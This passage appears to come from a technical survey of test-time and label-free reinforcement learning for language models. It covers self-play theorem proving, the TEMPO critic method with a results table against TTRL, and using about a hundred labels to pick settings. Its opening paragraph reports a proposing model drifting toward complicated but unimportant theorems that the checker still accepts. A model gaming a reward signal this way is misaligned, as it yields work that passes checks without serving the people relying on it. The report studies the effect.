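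Self-play is meant to avoid this by generating problems of suitable difficulty. One model proposes theorems and another tries to prove them, so that easier theorems lead to harder ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well enough connected to one another. In practice, the proposing model drifts toward theorems that are complicated but unimportant, and the checker doesn't prevent this because it confirms only that a theorem is true. The paper also addresses this weakness.

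### A critic trained on labeled problems

Many tasks have no exact checker but do have a stock of old problems with known answers. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO*, use such problems to train a critic, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The method works as follows:

1. Train the model and the critic on labeled problems, using true answers.
2. Update the critic on labeled problems, so that its estimate at each token moves toward 1 if the solution is correct and toward 0 if it isn't.
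3. Have the model write solutions to unlabeled test problems.
4. Use the critic's estimate at the end of each solution as the reward, and update the model.
5. Return to step 2.

The advantage at each token is the critic's final estimate of the chance that the solution is right, minus its estimate at that token. Suppose the critic gives each of eight solutions a 0.5 chance halfway through, then ends at 0.7 for three of them and 0.3 for the other five. The advantage at the halfway point is then +0.2 for the three and −0.2 for the five. If the critic is right, the model learns from the correct solutions even though they are in the minority.

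Zhang, Kong and colleagues treat correctness as a hidden variable. The critic estimates how likely each solution is to be correct, and the update shifts probability toward solutions in proportion to that estimate. In these terms, TTRL sets the estimate to 1 for solutions that reach the majority answer and 0 for all others, and never checks it against a known answer.

The labeled math problems came from DAPO-Math-17K. The models then trained without answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, a harder collection. AIME 2026 was held out.

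| Accuracy (%) | Before test-time training | TTRL | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, AIME 2024 | 33.0 | 40.8 | 51.1 |
| – solved in eight attempts | 56.1 | 45.6 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B, AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 22.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 26.3 | 29.0 | 42.7 |
| – solved in eight attempts | 53.0 | 30.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 21.9 | 13.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 42.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 |
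| – solved in eight attempts | 69.1 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2026 | 38.1 | 31.7 | 38.8 |

After training with TTRL, Qwen3-8B solved 29% of AIME 2024 problems when given one attempt and 30% when given eight, so it was giving nearly the same answer every time. TEMPO raised both figures. In runs of about 350 steps, TTRL leveled off and then declined, while TEMPO kept improving.

TTRL also lowered accuracy on the held-out problems, although in its original experiments, training on one benchmark had improved accuracy on others. This may be because the starting models here had already trained on true answers, so they probably had few formatting faults left to fix.

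TEMPO's own gains were mostly on the problems it trained on. It added 16 to 24 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.7 to 3.4 on AIME 2026. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the paper reports that Qwen3-8B trained with EMPO, another baseline, scored lower on AIME 2024 with eight attempts than with one, which is impossible if both scores come from the same samples.

The critic needed repeated updates. With a frozen critic, accuracy matched that of training with an updated critic for about 100 steps and then leveled off, probably because the model had begun writing solutions unlike those the critic had learned to judge. More training on the labeled problems alone brought almost no further gain.

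Results outside mathematics were more mixed. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, TEMPO raised OLMo 3 7B from 46.8% to 68.2%, while TTRL left it at 45.4%. But with Qwen3-8B, TTRL did slightly better than TEMPO on the same test, and it scored 41.1% to TEMPO's 37.2% on the held-out GPQA-Diamond.

A critic can detect the kinds of errors that appear in the labeled problems it was trained on, including errors the model makes confidently. Those problems give it no basis for judging misconceptions specific to a new subject. Using a critic also requires keeping a second model in memory and, in these experiments, about 13,000 to 17,000 labeled problems.

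### What a hundred labels can do

A much smaller set of labels can help if it is used only to choose settings or decide when to stop. Cygert and colleagues found no reliable label-free rule in their image experiments, but labels for 100 test images usually led to settings within one percentage point of the best. These settings matched or beat a middling choice in 24 of 30 combinations of method and dataset, while the settings with the lowest entropy did so in 8.

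The advantage of labels was larger in long runs. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C test images ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings copied from another dataset and 60.4% with the best settings. A hundred labels give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about five points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish 29% from 60%. Shafayat and colleagues similarly needed only about 170 labeled problems to find a good point to stop training a language model.

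Researchers can use labels this way to reject a bad run, but the labels don't change any individual update, so they can't correct an error that every available run shares. The labeled problems also have to test the ability that fails. When majority-vote training collapsed on Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that MATH-500 accuracy fell from 73.4% to 2.8%. On CRUXEval's code problems, which don't require a boxed answer, accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 52.8%. Someone monitoring the run with labeled code problems would have missed the collapse.
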